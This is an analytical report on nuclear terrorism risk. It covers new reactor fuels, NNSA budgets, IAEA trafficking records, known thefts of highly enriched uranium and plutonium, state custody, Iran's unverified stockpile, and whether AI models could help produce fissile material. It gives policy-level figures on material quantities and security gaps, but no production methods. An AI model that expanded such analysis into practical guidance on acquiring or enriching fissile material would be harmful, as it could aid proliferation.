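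### New fuels

Some of the gains from removing HEU could be lost as the nuclear industry turns to more sensitive fuels. Many small reactor designs use HALEU, uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%, because it lets a compact core run longer before refuelling. The Department of Energy plans to help a fuel company produce up to 1.5 tonnes of HALEU oxide. In May 2026 NNSA said it had moved 1.7 tonnes of HALEU from Japan to the United States. Salem (2026), in *NNSA completes largest international HALEU shipment*, describes this as reportedly the largest international transfer in the agency's history.

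Whether HALEU makes the world safer depends on what it replaces, and the same department is promoting it as a replacement for both more and less enriched fuel. Converting a research reactor from 90% enriched fuel to HALEU just below 20% leaves thieves with a much worse material for a weapon. But a power company that chooses HALEU over ordinary fuel at 5% is replacing a material that cannot explode in any quantity with one that, according to some analyses, could be used in a weapon.

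Supporters of the present rules can point out that a bomb made from HALEU would need much more uranium than one made from weapons-grade material, which is a real handicap for a small group. Critics reply that the rules were written for small research stocks and that commercial reactors would need tonnes. At just under 20% enrichment, the 1.7 tonnes in the Japanese shipment would contain up to 340 kg of uranium-235. That is 17 times the amount at which one proposal would require protection similar to Category I, which HALEU does not get now. Tightening the rules before companies build their plants would be cheaper than doing it afterwards.

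Some new reactors use HEU. IPFM (2026) reports that the first of China's new fast reactors runs on Russian HEU fuel, and an industry source says the second does too.

The dispute over plutonium is sharper. Surplus HEU can be blended with ordinary uranium, but the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, points out that there is no large stock of non-fissile plutonium to blend with surplus plutonium. That leaves burying it or using it in a reactor. The United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. The United States began building a plant in South Carolina to turn its share into reactor fuel, but abandoned the project in 2018 after the estimated cost rose sharply. It decided instead to mix the plutonium with an inert material and bury it in New Mexico.

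The agreement has since collapsed on both sides. Russia suspended its part in 2016 and formally withdrew in October 2025, IPFM reports. In May 2025 President Trump halted the American burial programme, except for the government's legal obligations to South Carolina, and ordered officials to offer the plutonium to industry. The Department of Energy (2026) is negotiating over nearly 20 tonnes, or about 2,500 significant quantities, with five companies, Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear. In November it also chose eight projects to share up to $50 million for research on fuels containing plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium (World Nuclear News, *Next-generation fuel projects get US federal funding*, 2026).

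The department calls the plutonium a waste liability that could become an energy asset. The companies would pay for their own processing plants and submit detailed security plans. The department promises binding safeguards, continuous monitoring and independent oversight. The American Nuclear Society argues that burning plutonium in a reactor makes it less attractive for weapons than diluting it does, and that burial is expensive and takes up space that other waste may need.

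*Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* (Kovac, 2026) reports that several experts consider the plan risky. The United States has no reactors running on mixed plutonium–uranium fuel, so the companies could receive the material long before anyone can burn it. NTI (2023) argues that other new reactor designs offer the same carbon-free power without plutonium, and that using plutonium as fuel has done little to solve the nuclear waste problem.

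The American Nuclear Society has a good point about where the plutonium ends up, but the risk of theft is greatest before it gets there. Turning weapon components into fuel means transporting plutonium, processing it as powder or liquid, and storing it at new sites with new staff. Accounting is least precise under these conditions, and insiders have the most opportunity to steal. Burial also involves processing and transport, but at fewer places and under government control throughout. The case for using the plutonium as fuel would be stronger if the reactors existed first and the companies received only as much plutonium as they could soon use.

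### American budgets

The United States has paid for much of the international work to secure and remove material. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from Nikitin and from the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The 2027 fiscal year began in October 2026.

| NNSA programme | 2024, enacted | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
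|---|---|---|---|
| Global Material Security: guarding material and catching smugglers | 524 | 525 | 391 |
| Material Management and Minimization: conversion, removal and disposal | 496 | 328 | 266 |
| Nuclear counterterrorism and incident response | 503 | 531 | 686 |
| All nonproliferation and counterterrorism | 2,581 | 2,367 | 2,390 |

The total for 2027 is almost unchanged from the year before, but the request would cut the guarding programme by 26% and the removal programme by 19%. Together the two would receive 36% less than in 2024, before allowing for inflation. NNSA says the guarding programme can draw on extra money Congress gave it in 2026. The removal programme used to pay for part of the plutonium disposal work that the president has halted. The cuts to work on securing and removing material abroad may therefore be smaller than these percentages.

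Even so, the request would shift money from securing material at its source to stopping the later stages of a plot. It would add 29% to spending on counterterrorism and incident response, which includes teams that search for and disable nuclear devices. Levi's case for defences at every stage partly supports that increase, but he and Bunn both put security at the source first.

The administration also requested $27.4 billion for nuclear weapons work, an increase of 35% and about 42 times its request for the guarding and removal programmes combined. In June 2026 the armed services committees of both houses backed the nonproliferation request in full. The House Appropriations Committee's bill, as it stood in July, would give NNSA 17% less overall than requested.

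## What smuggling seizures reveal

Guards and removal programmes have not prevented every theft. Bunn (2012), in *Beyond Crises*, counted about twenty well-documented cases in which people stole or smuggled HEU or plutonium. No public evidence shows that a terrorist group has ever received a useful amount. But the recorded cases largely involve thieves and smugglers who failed, and specialists disagree about how many others succeeded.

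### The IAEA's database

The main public record is a short summary of the Incident and Trafficking Database, which the IAEA set up in 1995. The database's 145 participating states report voluntarily when nuclear or other radioactive material goes missing, turns up unexpectedly or appears on the black market. According to Nuclear Engineering International, only these states have full access, and Interpol and a few other international bodies have limited access.

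The IAEA counted 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025 in its March 2026 summary. Most of the lost or stolen items were radioactive sources used in industry, medicine or materials testing. Thieves may take a device containing such a source because they think it will sell for a good price second-hand or as scrap (Nuclear News, *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*, 2026).

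The IAEA sorts incidents by whether they involved trafficking or malicious use, as far as the reporting state can tell. Of these incidents, 359 (8%) were confirmed or likely cases, and 3,147 (68%) were not, or probably not. For the other 1,120 (24%), the state did not supply enough information to decide. The definitions in the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* count scams, in which someone offers harmless material as nuclear, so some of the 359 involved nothing radioactive. Some of the 1,120 undecided incidents, however, may have been real trafficking.

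About 14% of the 4,626 incidents, or some 650, involved nuclear material, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Most kinds of nuclear material, including natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, are useless in a bomb. Because the 14% is a share of all incidents rather than of the 359, it doesn't show how many trafficking cases involved nuclear material.

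The latest available count of trafficking incidents involving HEU and plutonium is from 2019. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* gives 290 trafficking incidents up to that point, 12 involving enriched uranium and two involving plutonium. Those 14 were about one in 260 of all incidents then in the database. The trafficking group has since grown by 69 incidents, so the number involving HEU or plutonium may now be slightly higher.

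The IAEA used to publish a list of individual HEU and plutonium incidents but stopped updating it after 2008. Bunn counted 18 incidents on the list for 1993 to 2007. Three were accidental losses and 15 were deliberate, five of them involving less than a gram. He reached his total of about twenty by adding two later seizures and three Russian thefts from 1992 and 1993 that Russia had not confirmed to the agency. He also wrote that the US government regards a significant number of further cases as confirmed but keeps them secret.

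The database therefore gives a minimum count, and its yearly totals are a poor guide to whether smuggling is increasing. Only 34 states reported anything in 2025. Reported incidents rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the increase to states submitting old cases. An earlier jump, in 2006 and 2007, occurred because one state changed how it reported.

### The known thefts of HEU and plutonium

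The best-known thief is Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow. Over several months in 1992 he stole about 1.5 kg of uranium enriched to 90% without the institute noticing. Inflation had wiped out much of his pay, and he later said he had wanted a new refrigerator and stove. He had no buyer for the uranium. Police found it by chance that October when they arrested acquaintances of his for stealing batteries.

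The table lists this theft and seven later cases. The last column compares each amount with a significant quantity, counting only the uranium-235 in HEU.

| Place and year | Material | Who had it | How the authorities found it | Share of a significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podolsk, 1992 | 1.5 kg HEU | An engineer at the institute | By chance, during another arrest | 5% |
| St Petersburg, March 1994 | 3 kg HEU | A man who had stolen it from a nuclear plant | Police arrested him before he could sell it | 11% |
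| Munich, August 1994 | 363 g plutonium | A Colombian and two Spaniards | Police and intelligence sting | 5% |
| Prague, December 1994 | 2.7 kg HEU | A Czech nuclear physicist and two men from the former Soviet Union | Anonymous tip | 10% |
| Georgian–Armenian border, 2003 | 170 g HEU | An Armenian, Garik Dadayan | Radiation detectors | 0.6% |
| Tbilisi, 2006 | 80–100 g HEU | A Russian food trader, Oleg Khinsagov | Sting | 0.3–0.4% |
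| Tbilisi, 2010 | 18 g HEU | An Armenian businessman and an Armenian physicist | Sting | Less than 0.1% |
| Moldova, 2011 | 4.4 g HEU | A group of six | Sting | Less than 0.02% |

The eight seizures together come to less than a third of one significant quantity, and none alone would count as Category I material. Investigators traced the material to Russian sites or suspected it came from them, although Russia has disputed some of these findings.

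The Munich case caused a political scandal in Germany. The sellers had reportedly promised about 4 kg of plutonium to would-be buyers who were working for the authorities. Opposition politicians accused the foreign intelligence service of creating the deal it then exposed, and a parliamentary committee spent years investigating.

Khinsagov, who normally sold fish and sausages, also dealt with undercover agents. According to World Nuclear News' *Weapons material trader jailed*, Georgian officers posed as members of a terrorist group and offered him $1 million for a sample. He told them he had another two or three kilograms at home in Vladikavkaz, in southern Russia. The article dates the arrest to 2005 and gives the weight as 100 g, while the IAEA's list gives February 2006 and 79.5 g.

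The men arrested in 2010 also claimed that more uranium was available. Georgian investigators concluded that their supplier was Dadayan, whom border guards had caught seven years earlier. In Moldova the sellers offered nine kilograms for $31 million. At that price, enough weapons-grade uranium for a significant quantity would cost nearly $100 million. Moldovan officials said that ring members still at large had one kilogram.

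Bunn thought the Moldova case was potentially the most serious in years because it appeared to involve a real buyer, who had escaped. In 2006 he had found no known theft that involved a real buyer. But a small sample and a seller's promise are weak evidence that nine kilograms existed. As far as the public record shows, neither that stock nor Khinsagov's has ever been found.

### The arrests of 2025 and 2026

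On 7 October 2026 Georgia's security service announced the arrest of a man who had allegedly planned to sell uranium-238 to a foreigner for $700,000. The Jerusalem Post's *Georgia arrests man for attempting sale of uranium-238 to foreign national* describes a video of agents testing two small containers, one of which seems to hold a pale powder. The announcement did not say how much the uranium weighed, but this hardly matters because uranium-238 is not fissile, as DFWatch's *Uranium suspect charged* (2026) points out.

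Two days earlier, an American had admitted to trading in plutonium, which is fissile. Jacob Miller ran a business that sold samples of the chemical elements, according to the US Department of Justice's *Massachusetts Man Pleads Guilty to Illegally Importing and Selling Plutonium From Russia* (2026). WRGA's *Massachusetts felon pleads guilty after DOJ says he sold Russian plutonium* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he sold plutonium to about 67 customers between December 2020 and March 2025.

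The Moscow Times' *В США начали судить американца, который торговал купленным в России плутонием* (2026) adds that his stock included plutonium-239 from an old Soviet smoke detector, at $500 a sample. Weapon designers want this isotope, but smoke detectors contain milligrams of it at most. At a generous 10 milligrams per sample, 67 samples would contain two-thirds of a gram. A significant quantity would take 800,000 samples and cost $400 million.

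Miller's case is more useful as evidence of how much the authorities miss. Massachusetts officials found him selling depleted uranium on eBay in 2014, and he promised to stop dealing in radioactive materials. He then sold plutonium online for more than four years. A steady trade in tiny samples can evidently last for years, even when officials already know the seller. Kilograms of plutonium would be harder to sell unnoticed, because they come from guarded stores and intelligence agencies look for them.

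Georgia has announced several other arrests since the summer of 2025, and many of the suspects were trying to buy:

- In July 2025 police in Batumi arrested a Georgian who was trying to sell uranium for $3 million, along with his Turkish customer. FBC News' *Georgia stops sale of $3 million of uranium* (2025) reports the security service's statement that the uranium could have gone into a deadly bomb.
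- In October 2025 police in Tbilisi arrested three Chinese citizens. Civil.ge's *Georgia Arrests Three Chinese Nationals Over Attempt to Buy Uranium Illegally* says they wanted two kilograms of uranium for $400,000 and had been searching the country for it.
- In February 2026 police in Kutaisi arrested two foreigners who planned to spend $3 million on uranium and caesium-137, according to Reuters' *Georgia arrests two foreigners trying to purchase uranium* (2026).

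None of these reports gives the uranium's enrichment, so nobody can judge the claim about a bomb. Even if the uranium were weapons-grade, two kilograms would be far less than a significant quantity.

The prices are also uninformative. Natural uranium costs at most a few hundred dollars a kilogram on the legal market, but the Chinese buyers were apparently willing to pay $200,000. OCCRP's *Georgia* describes an earlier Georgian case in which six people wanted $200 million for their uranium. Such prices suggest that many people in the trade do not know what they are buying or selling, or hope that the other side does not.

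The run of arrests may also reflect more police work rather than more smuggling. OC Media reports that Georgian officials say the security service has better resources and that its operational information grew about 24-fold in six months.

### Al-Qaeda as a customer

Al-Qaeda had money and wanted nuclear material, so its experience is a better test of the market than most police cases. Jamal al-Fadl, a former member, testified in New York in 2001 about negotiations in Sudan in the early 1990s. The sellers wanted $1.5 million for a metal cylinder that supposedly contained South African uranium. Al-Fadl helped arrange the deal and received $10,000, but did not know whether al-Qaeda ever completed the purchase. No evidence has emerged that the cylinder contained HEU, and several later accounts describe the offer as a swindle.

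The group was still trying a decade later. George Tenet, who directed the CIA until 2004, wrote in his memoir that al-Qaeda's leaders in Saudi Arabia negotiated in 2002 and 2003 for what they believed were three Russian nuclear devices. A senior member told them that no price was too high if a Pakistani expert confirmed the devices were real. He also warned them that swindlers had cheated al-Qaeda before. No such devices have ever been found.

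While al-Qaeda was trying to buy uranium in Sudan, genuine stolen HEU was for sale in Europe. The men in Prague had 2.7 kg of it in 1994, and the thief in St Petersburg had slightly more. As far as anyone knows, al-Qaeda never found any of these sellers, even though it had a wealthy leader and Russian stores were then at their least secure. This is strong evidence against an open market where anyone with enough money could buy a bomb's worth. It is weaker evidence against private deals, because a group with better contacts in Russia or in organised crime might have found a seller.

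### How much of the trade goes unseen

People who suspect a large hidden trade point out that successful sales don't lead to arrests. Police found Smirnov by accident, and more careful thieves may never have come to their attention. Facility operators are unlikely to detect the thefts that police miss, because they have rarely noticed thefts themselves.

Small seizures can also come from much larger stocks, which is why Bunn includes even those of less than a gram. In June 1994 German police in Landshut seized 0.8 g of HEU. Six months later Czech police seized the 2.7 kg in Prague, more than three thousand times as much, and laboratory analysis showed that the two batches had the same composition.

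An American case from the 1960s suggests that a large theft might never lead to a seizure. Hundreds of kilograms of HEU, enough for several bombs, appeared to be missing from a privately run plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Bunn thinks the evidence, on balance, suggests that senior managers stole a large amount for Israel, but he doubts that anyone will ever know for sure. The plant's accounting was so poor that ordinary processing losses might explain at least part of the gap. If it was a theft, the managers already had a state as their customer and did not need to find a buyer on the black market.

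Some would-be thieves have also been far more capable than the sellers in the table. Bunn cites terrorist teams that scouted Russian nuclear weapon stores in 2001, and two armed groups that in 2007 broke into a South African site holding hundreds of kilograms of HEU. No material is known to have been stolen in either case.

The other view is that the known cases represent most of a small and incompetent market. In Munich, in Moldova and twice in Tbilisi, the buyers were police agents. A sting can expose a smuggler who would otherwise have found a terrorist buyer, but it can also create a deal that would never have happened. Khinsagov might have kept his uranium for years without finding a buyer. According to Physics Today, the IAEA finds that most traffickers are opportunists with few resources, little technical skill and improvised plans.

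Seizures of kilogram quantities of fissile material stopped in the mid-1990s. Since then, Russia and its neighbours have tightened security at storage sites, and many more borders have radiation detectors. If large amounts were still moving regularly, better detection should have produced at least a few large seizures. The usual objection, that police catch amateurs and miss professionals, is plausible but impossible to check if professionals never leave any trace.

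The IAEA's judgement about professional smugglers has shifted. BusinessLIVE's *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows* (2024) quotes the agency as saying that better-organised cases were rare and that none had occurred "for almost a decade". In its 2026 summary, the agency said that a few cases reported over the past decade had appeared more organised and better resourced. New cases may have occurred, states may have reported old ones late, or the agency may have been counting from a different date. The agency also said it did not know how many sales had succeeded.

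The number of unseen cases depends on a detection rate that nobody has measured. If the authorities discover half of all thefts and smuggling attempts, the twenty known cases imply another twenty; if they discover a tenth, there are 180 more. But even 180 unseen cases of 100 g each would add up to only 18 kg of HEU, which is less than a significant quantity and would be scattered among many people. The danger is that a few unseen cases could be much larger than the known ones, and an average from the known cases cannot rule that out.

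How often independent sources find the same smuggling networks offers some evidence of the size of the trade. Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. By the same method, if border detectors and informants each identified ten networks independently, and five were on both lists, the estimated total would be 20. If only one was on both lists, it would be 100.

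Nine of the about twenty known real cases trace back to just three batches or suppliers, which suggests that the material came from a few leaks rather than a busy trade. Laboratories matched the Landshut and Prague uranium with uranium from two more Czech seizures in 1995, and the Moldovan uranium with samples that police had seized in Bulgaria in 1999 and in Paris in 2001. Dadayan was involved in the Georgian cases of both 2003 and 2010.

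This is far from proof, because the method assumes that each seizure is independent, whereas police keep watching smugglers they already know, which makes the trade look smaller than it is. The same HEU also apparently surfaced in three countries over twelve years, so somebody kept a supply of it all that time, and nobody has publicly accounted for the rest. The most reasonable reading of the seizures is that few thefts of HEU or plutonium have occurred, but the authorities have not recovered all the stolen material.

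The evidence most likely to be valuable in changing that judgement would be accurate inventories at the sites where the material originated, because they would reveal losses whether or not anyone tried to sell the material. A shortfall of several kilograms beyond measurement error would support the idea of a hidden trade, while stocks that repeatedly matched the records would count against it. However, records from the 1990s may be too poor for this comparison.

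Investigators could also learn a lot from the buyers. Payments for genuine material, or captured documents describing a terrorist group's successful purchase, would show that the market worked for at least one buyer. More accounts like al-Qaeda's, of rich groups that searched for years and met only swindlers, would suggest that the market does not work.

Laboratory analysis can sometimes link a sample to a particular plant, and that plant's records may show when the material left. If new seizures kept leading back to thefts from the 1990s, the remaining danger would come mainly from old stolen stocks, whereas recent thefts would mean that today's guards were failing. The records and comparison samples for most known cases are in Russia, which has largely stopped cooperating with Western governments on nuclear security.

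## Whether a state could give material away or lose control of it

The thieves in the known smuggling cases took small amounts from guarded stores. A terrorist group could get far more at once if a government chose to supply it, or collapsed and left its stores without reliable guards. Robert Litwak argues in the Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* that every route to a terrorist bomb depends on some state's deliberate act or negligence. Threats of retaliation may prevent a state from deliberately supplying material, but they cannot make a collapsing state guard its stores.

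### Why a government would hesitate

Lieber and Press (2013) note in *The Sham of All Fears* that many analysts have worried a hostile state could secretly give a nuclear weapon or fissile material to a sympathetic group. In this scenario, the group would attack a common enemy, and the state would escape retaliation because nobody could prove its involvement.

Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, reply that the state would not stay anonymous. They looked at how often investigators identify the group behind a conventional attack. The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a short version of their argument, puts the rate at 73% for past high-casualty attacks and 97% for attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally.

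Once investigators knew which group was responsible, they would have very few governments to suspect, because few countries sponsor terrorism and few groups have more than one sponsor. By Lieber and Press's count, Pakistan was the only sponsor in 2013 that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. Lieber and Press conclude that handing over a weapon would be "as suicidal as launching a nuclear strike directly".

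They also doubt that a victim would wait for proof before retaliating. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism?* recounts their hypothetical example of a Hezbollah nuclear attack on Israel. If Israel's leaders suspected that Iran had supplied the bomb, doubts would hardly stop them from striking back.

The percentages come from conventional attacks, where investigators often have witnesses, recordings or a surviving attacker. A nuclear explosion would destroy much of the evidence at the scene, but the investigation would also be far larger. Deterrence does not require certain identification, because even if the chance of identification were 73%, a government would be staking its survival on roughly a one-in-four chance that nobody identified the group it had supplied.

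More states could be suspected of giving terrorists a bomb now than in 2013. Iran has accumulated enough HEU for about ten bombs, and in 2017 the United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Knowing which group was responsible would often still identify the sponsor, because the sponsors mostly support different groups. Roecker's *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* links Iran to Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis, and Pakistan to the Haqqani Network and Lashkar-e-Taiba. Identifying the sponsor would be much harder for a new group with no known sponsor, though a government would have little reason to trust such a group with a bomb.

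A state may find it hard to trust even a group it has long sponsored. Roecker, who works on nuclear materials security at NTI, notes that some sponsored groups have acted against their sponsors' interests. A government that gave away enough HEU for a bomb could not be sure where the bomb would go off, and it would still face retaliation.

### What nuclear forensics can establish

Nuclear forensics is the laboratory analysis of nuclear material, or of debris from an explosion, to find out where it came from. Analysts learn most from material that police have intercepted. They can measure its enrichment or its mix of plutonium isotopes, look for telltale impurities and estimate when it was last purified. After an explosion, they could still tell whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium and work out some of the material's original composition, but less precisely.

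To trace material to its source using these measurements, a laboratory needs samples or records from the plants that might have made it. Governments keep most such information about their military stocks secret, so a laboratory can often rule out a source more confidently than it can name one. Analysts matched the Moldovan uranium with another seizure, but such a match does not by itself show which site the material came from or who took it.

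The producer may also not be the last owner. Because the United States exported HEU for research reactors, a thief could have stolen American uranium thousands of kilometres from any American plant. A laboratory cannot tell whether a government gave the material away or someone stole it. Investigators would need informers, intercepted messages or financial records to establish that.

Lieber and Press's argument is less affected by these limits than one based on forensics alone, because it starts from the group and its allies. But investigators who reason this way could wrongly conclude that a sponsor gave the group material that it had stolen from the sponsor or bought from someone else. A policy of punishing whichever state the material came from would give governments a reason to guard their stocks better, but also a reason to conceal a theft, when an early warning might be the best chance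 of recovering the material.

### Rogue officials and doomed regimes

Deterrence is aimed at leaders who control their country's material and want their government to survive. A corrupt or fanatical official might do neither, and if he sold fissile material, he would profit even though his country would face the retaliation. A. Q. Khan's career shows that a senior figure can run a nuclear export business for years, although he supplied states rather than terrorists and people still dispute how much Pakistan's leaders knew.

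This is insider theft by someone who may command the other insiders. Bunn concludes from the suspected theft at Apollo, Pennsylvania, that a site has to guard against theft by its senior managers as well as by other insiders. Rules that require two people to be present are of little use if both report to the thief.

The threat of destruction does little to deter a regime that expects to fall whatever it does. Its leaders might give material away out of revenge. They might equally keep it as their last bargaining chip, and they would need subordinates willing to carry out the transfer and face the consequences. Iran has come closest to a real test. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the American and Israeli attacks that began on 28 February 2026 killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other top officials. No public evidence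 shows that the survivors have given enriched uranium to any armed group, but the regime did not fall, so it still had something to lose.

### Coups, collapse and the Soviet break-up

Several nuclear states have come close to losing control of a weapon. During the French generals' revolt in Algeria in 1961, it was unclear which side the guards of a nuclear test device would obey, and its core crossed the desert in a small Citroën. In China, radical factions among the people running nuclear facilities fought for control of them. As Soviet authority weakened, troops used cannon fire to cut a trench in a runway and scare off a crowd, so they could fly nuclear weapons out before armed gangs arrived.

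The collapse of the Soviet Union is the largest test so far of whether a state can lose control of its nuclear weapons, because it left them in four countries. Russia took back the warheads from the other three, and nobody has shown that any went missing. Alexander Lebed, a former secretary of Russia's Security Council, claimed in 1997 that many small portable bombs were unaccounted for. The Russian government denied it, and none has surfaced.

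HEU and plutonium have gone missing, though no recorded theft amounted to a significant quantity. One reason they were easier to steal than warheads is probably that soldiers can count warheads, while a worker can take uranium a little at a time from a plant with only approximate records.

A state's collapse can evidently weaken nuclear security for years after the government has regained formal control of its sites. Bunn observes that the known thefts did not occur during political turmoil, and he blames complacency more than crisis. This is true of the moment of collapse, but it understates the later effects. Leonid Smirnov, an impoverished engineer, stole uranium within a year of the Soviet Union's end, from an institute that was still operating.

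No one can rule out the disappearance of larger amounts either. In 1996 the US Department of Energy listed 2.8 tonnes of its plutonium as unaccounted for, and a later report listed 3.2 tonnes of HEU. Together these would be enough for hundreds of bombs. Bunn thinks it very likely that some of the material went into waste, some never existed because officials had overestimated production, and none was stolen. But even in a rich and stable country the records are too poor to confirm this, and Soviet records are unlikely to be better.

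The next case may also turn out worse than the Soviet one. The Soviet army did not split into warring sides, Russia took charge of the weapons, and the other governments cooperated with American help. In a civil war, rival forces might fight over a storage site or abandon it. Bunn considered North Korea and Pakistan the most urgent cases in 2012. Another contributor to the same volume argued that political turmoil had never seriously threatened Pakistan's control of its weapons. Bunn was less reassured, because well-organised attackers had struck the Pakistani army's headquarters and a naval base, apparently with inside help.

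### Iran's uranium

War has left a large stock of HEU outside international inspection. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg partly from the plants' past operating records.

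At 60% enrichment, the whole stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Officials usually say that Iran could make about ten bombs if it enriched the uranium further. But the stock is already HEU, so it would be valuable even to a terrorist group without an enrichment plant. The group would still have to convert it to metal, because Iran stored it as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process.

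The United States joined the bombing on 22 June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. The agency aims to check HEU every month, but it has not seen Iran's since then. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that by late February 2026 Iran had admitted inspectors to every undamaged facility that held nuclear material, but to none of the bombed ones. On 6 February the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images could not show whether the vehicles were moving any of the uranium.

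On 27 February 2026, the Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* reported that the IAEA and Western powers believed most of Iran's highly enriched uranium was intact. The new war began the next day. Particle News' *IAEA Says Most of Iran’s Highly Enriched Uranium Likely Remains at Isfahan* reported that spring that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, still thought most of it was probably at Isfahan.

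That was an estimate, and formally the agency claims to know much less. On 4 June 2026 it wrote that it could not provide "any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. Four days later, Grossi told its board that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" (IAEA 2026). This is the unbroken record of measurements, seals and camera footage that lets inspectors account for material between visits. If inspectors return, they will have to establish from scratch how much uranium there is, and Iran may not be able to show what happened to any that is missing.

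The situation had not improved by 13 November 2026, when the agency sent its members another report. Since the war began, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched fuel. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the 2025 bombing, or whether the plant contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

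However, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said on 5 December 2026 that the United States knows where the enriched uranium is and has "exquisite" intelligence on Iran's nuclear activities, as i24NEWS's *CIA chief* (2026) reports. He may be right, since the CIA has sources that the IAEA lacks. But outsiders cannot check the claim, and it seems somewhat inconsistent with a recent American offer of up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme.

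Iran told the agency in November that it would not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks. On 19 November its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption was blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. The same day the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran has a military reason for secrecy, since any storage site it declares could become a target. But secrecy also means that nobody outside the country would notice if some of the uranium disappeared.

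Inspectors count material but do not guard it, so their absence does not mean that Iran has lost control. The risk of terrorism depends more on who has custody. Ratcliffe said that the Revolutionary Guards, rather than the clerics, now run the country and could remove the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei. Roecker says the Guards fund, and probably arm, Iran's allied groups. Whoever controls the uranium may therefore work closely with people who already smuggle weapons to Hezbollah and the Houthis. While the Guards govern, they have as much to lose from retaliation as any other government. The danger would be greater if they split or if a local commander acted alone.

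### How far state custody can be relied on

In Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism, raising the chance that a state would agree to a request for material from 5% to 20% raises the risk of an attack within a decade from 29% to about 33%. A state's collapse would increase the risk mainly through disloyal staff and the black market. Doubling the chances of success on both those routes raises the risk to about 45%. One country's collapse would probably not double those chances worldwide, but it could raise the risk more than any plausible change in governments' willingness to supply terrorists.

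Deliberate transfer weakens the barrier only slightly. Loss of control weakens it more, because the barrier depends on governments that can pay guards, keep records and get their orders followed. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% is equivalent to only about 1/2,800 of the world's highly enriched uranium, yet losing a tenth of Iran's stock could give a group enough for a bomb.

The surest remedy is to remove or dilute such material while someone still has the authority to agree. Kazakhstan's government agreed to this in 1994. Grossi has proposed the same for Iran's uranium, but Iranian officials were still refusing to send it abroad in November 2026, according to the International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026).

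## Whether AI could make fissile material easier to produce

Guarding or diluting existing stocks would give less protection if AI made highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium much easier to produce. AI might do this by supplying knowledge, making the equipment easier to obtain or helping to conceal a plant. A small state that lacks only engineers would gain far more from this help than a terrorist group that also lacks land, factories and a lawful way to buy uranium.

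### What a model could teach

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) argue that large language models may soon do work that has always required skilled nuclear staff, such as guiding decisions about enrichment plants, reactors and reprocessing. Developers could create such a tool without intending to. They train general-purpose models in mathematics, coding and science because customers pay for those skills, and the models gain some competence in nuclear engineering as a result.

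Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist who has studied why nuclear assistance often fails, expects much less. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages: new users get access to it, they put it to work, they rebuild the rest of their programme around it, and other countries react. Each stage has its own obstacles, so access alone guarantees little. He notes that states transferred sensitive nuclear technology at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002, with limited success.

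Montgomery even argues that A. Q. Khan's network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Its customers struggled with the design, and because they all used the same parts, intelligence agencies learned what to look for. Knowledge of the design later helped sabotage Iran's enrichment programme. He expects AI to have a small net effect for similar reasons, since advances that help proliferators also tend to prompt better controls.

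Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI differs from the hardware in those cases because most states will already have people who use it every day. They compare this situation to Ukraine's, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the army's drone operations.

The reply is strongest on tacit knowledge. A model that could interpret test results and suggest causes might have given Libya some of the experience that Khan could not sell it. But advice would not have given Libya the industry to make replacement parts. Enrichment plants, unlike the drones the Ukrainian hobbyists could buy, are not sold in shops.

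AI may also matter less to states than either side of this argument suggests. If Kemp is right about basic centrifuges, nearly all states can already build them without AI. Allison and Herzog themselves count roughly ten technologically advanced states that know the whole process of making nuclear fuel but have not built weapons. Politics is the main thing holding these states back, and AI would only shorten a programme they could already complete.

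A non-state group might learn more from AI than a state would, but it would be less able to use that knowledge. Aum Shinrikyo gave up its nuclear effort while still looking for uranium ore, long before it needed to know how to enrich uranium. AI could replace some of the engineers in a secret project, but not the technicians who have to work on site.

### Printing the parts

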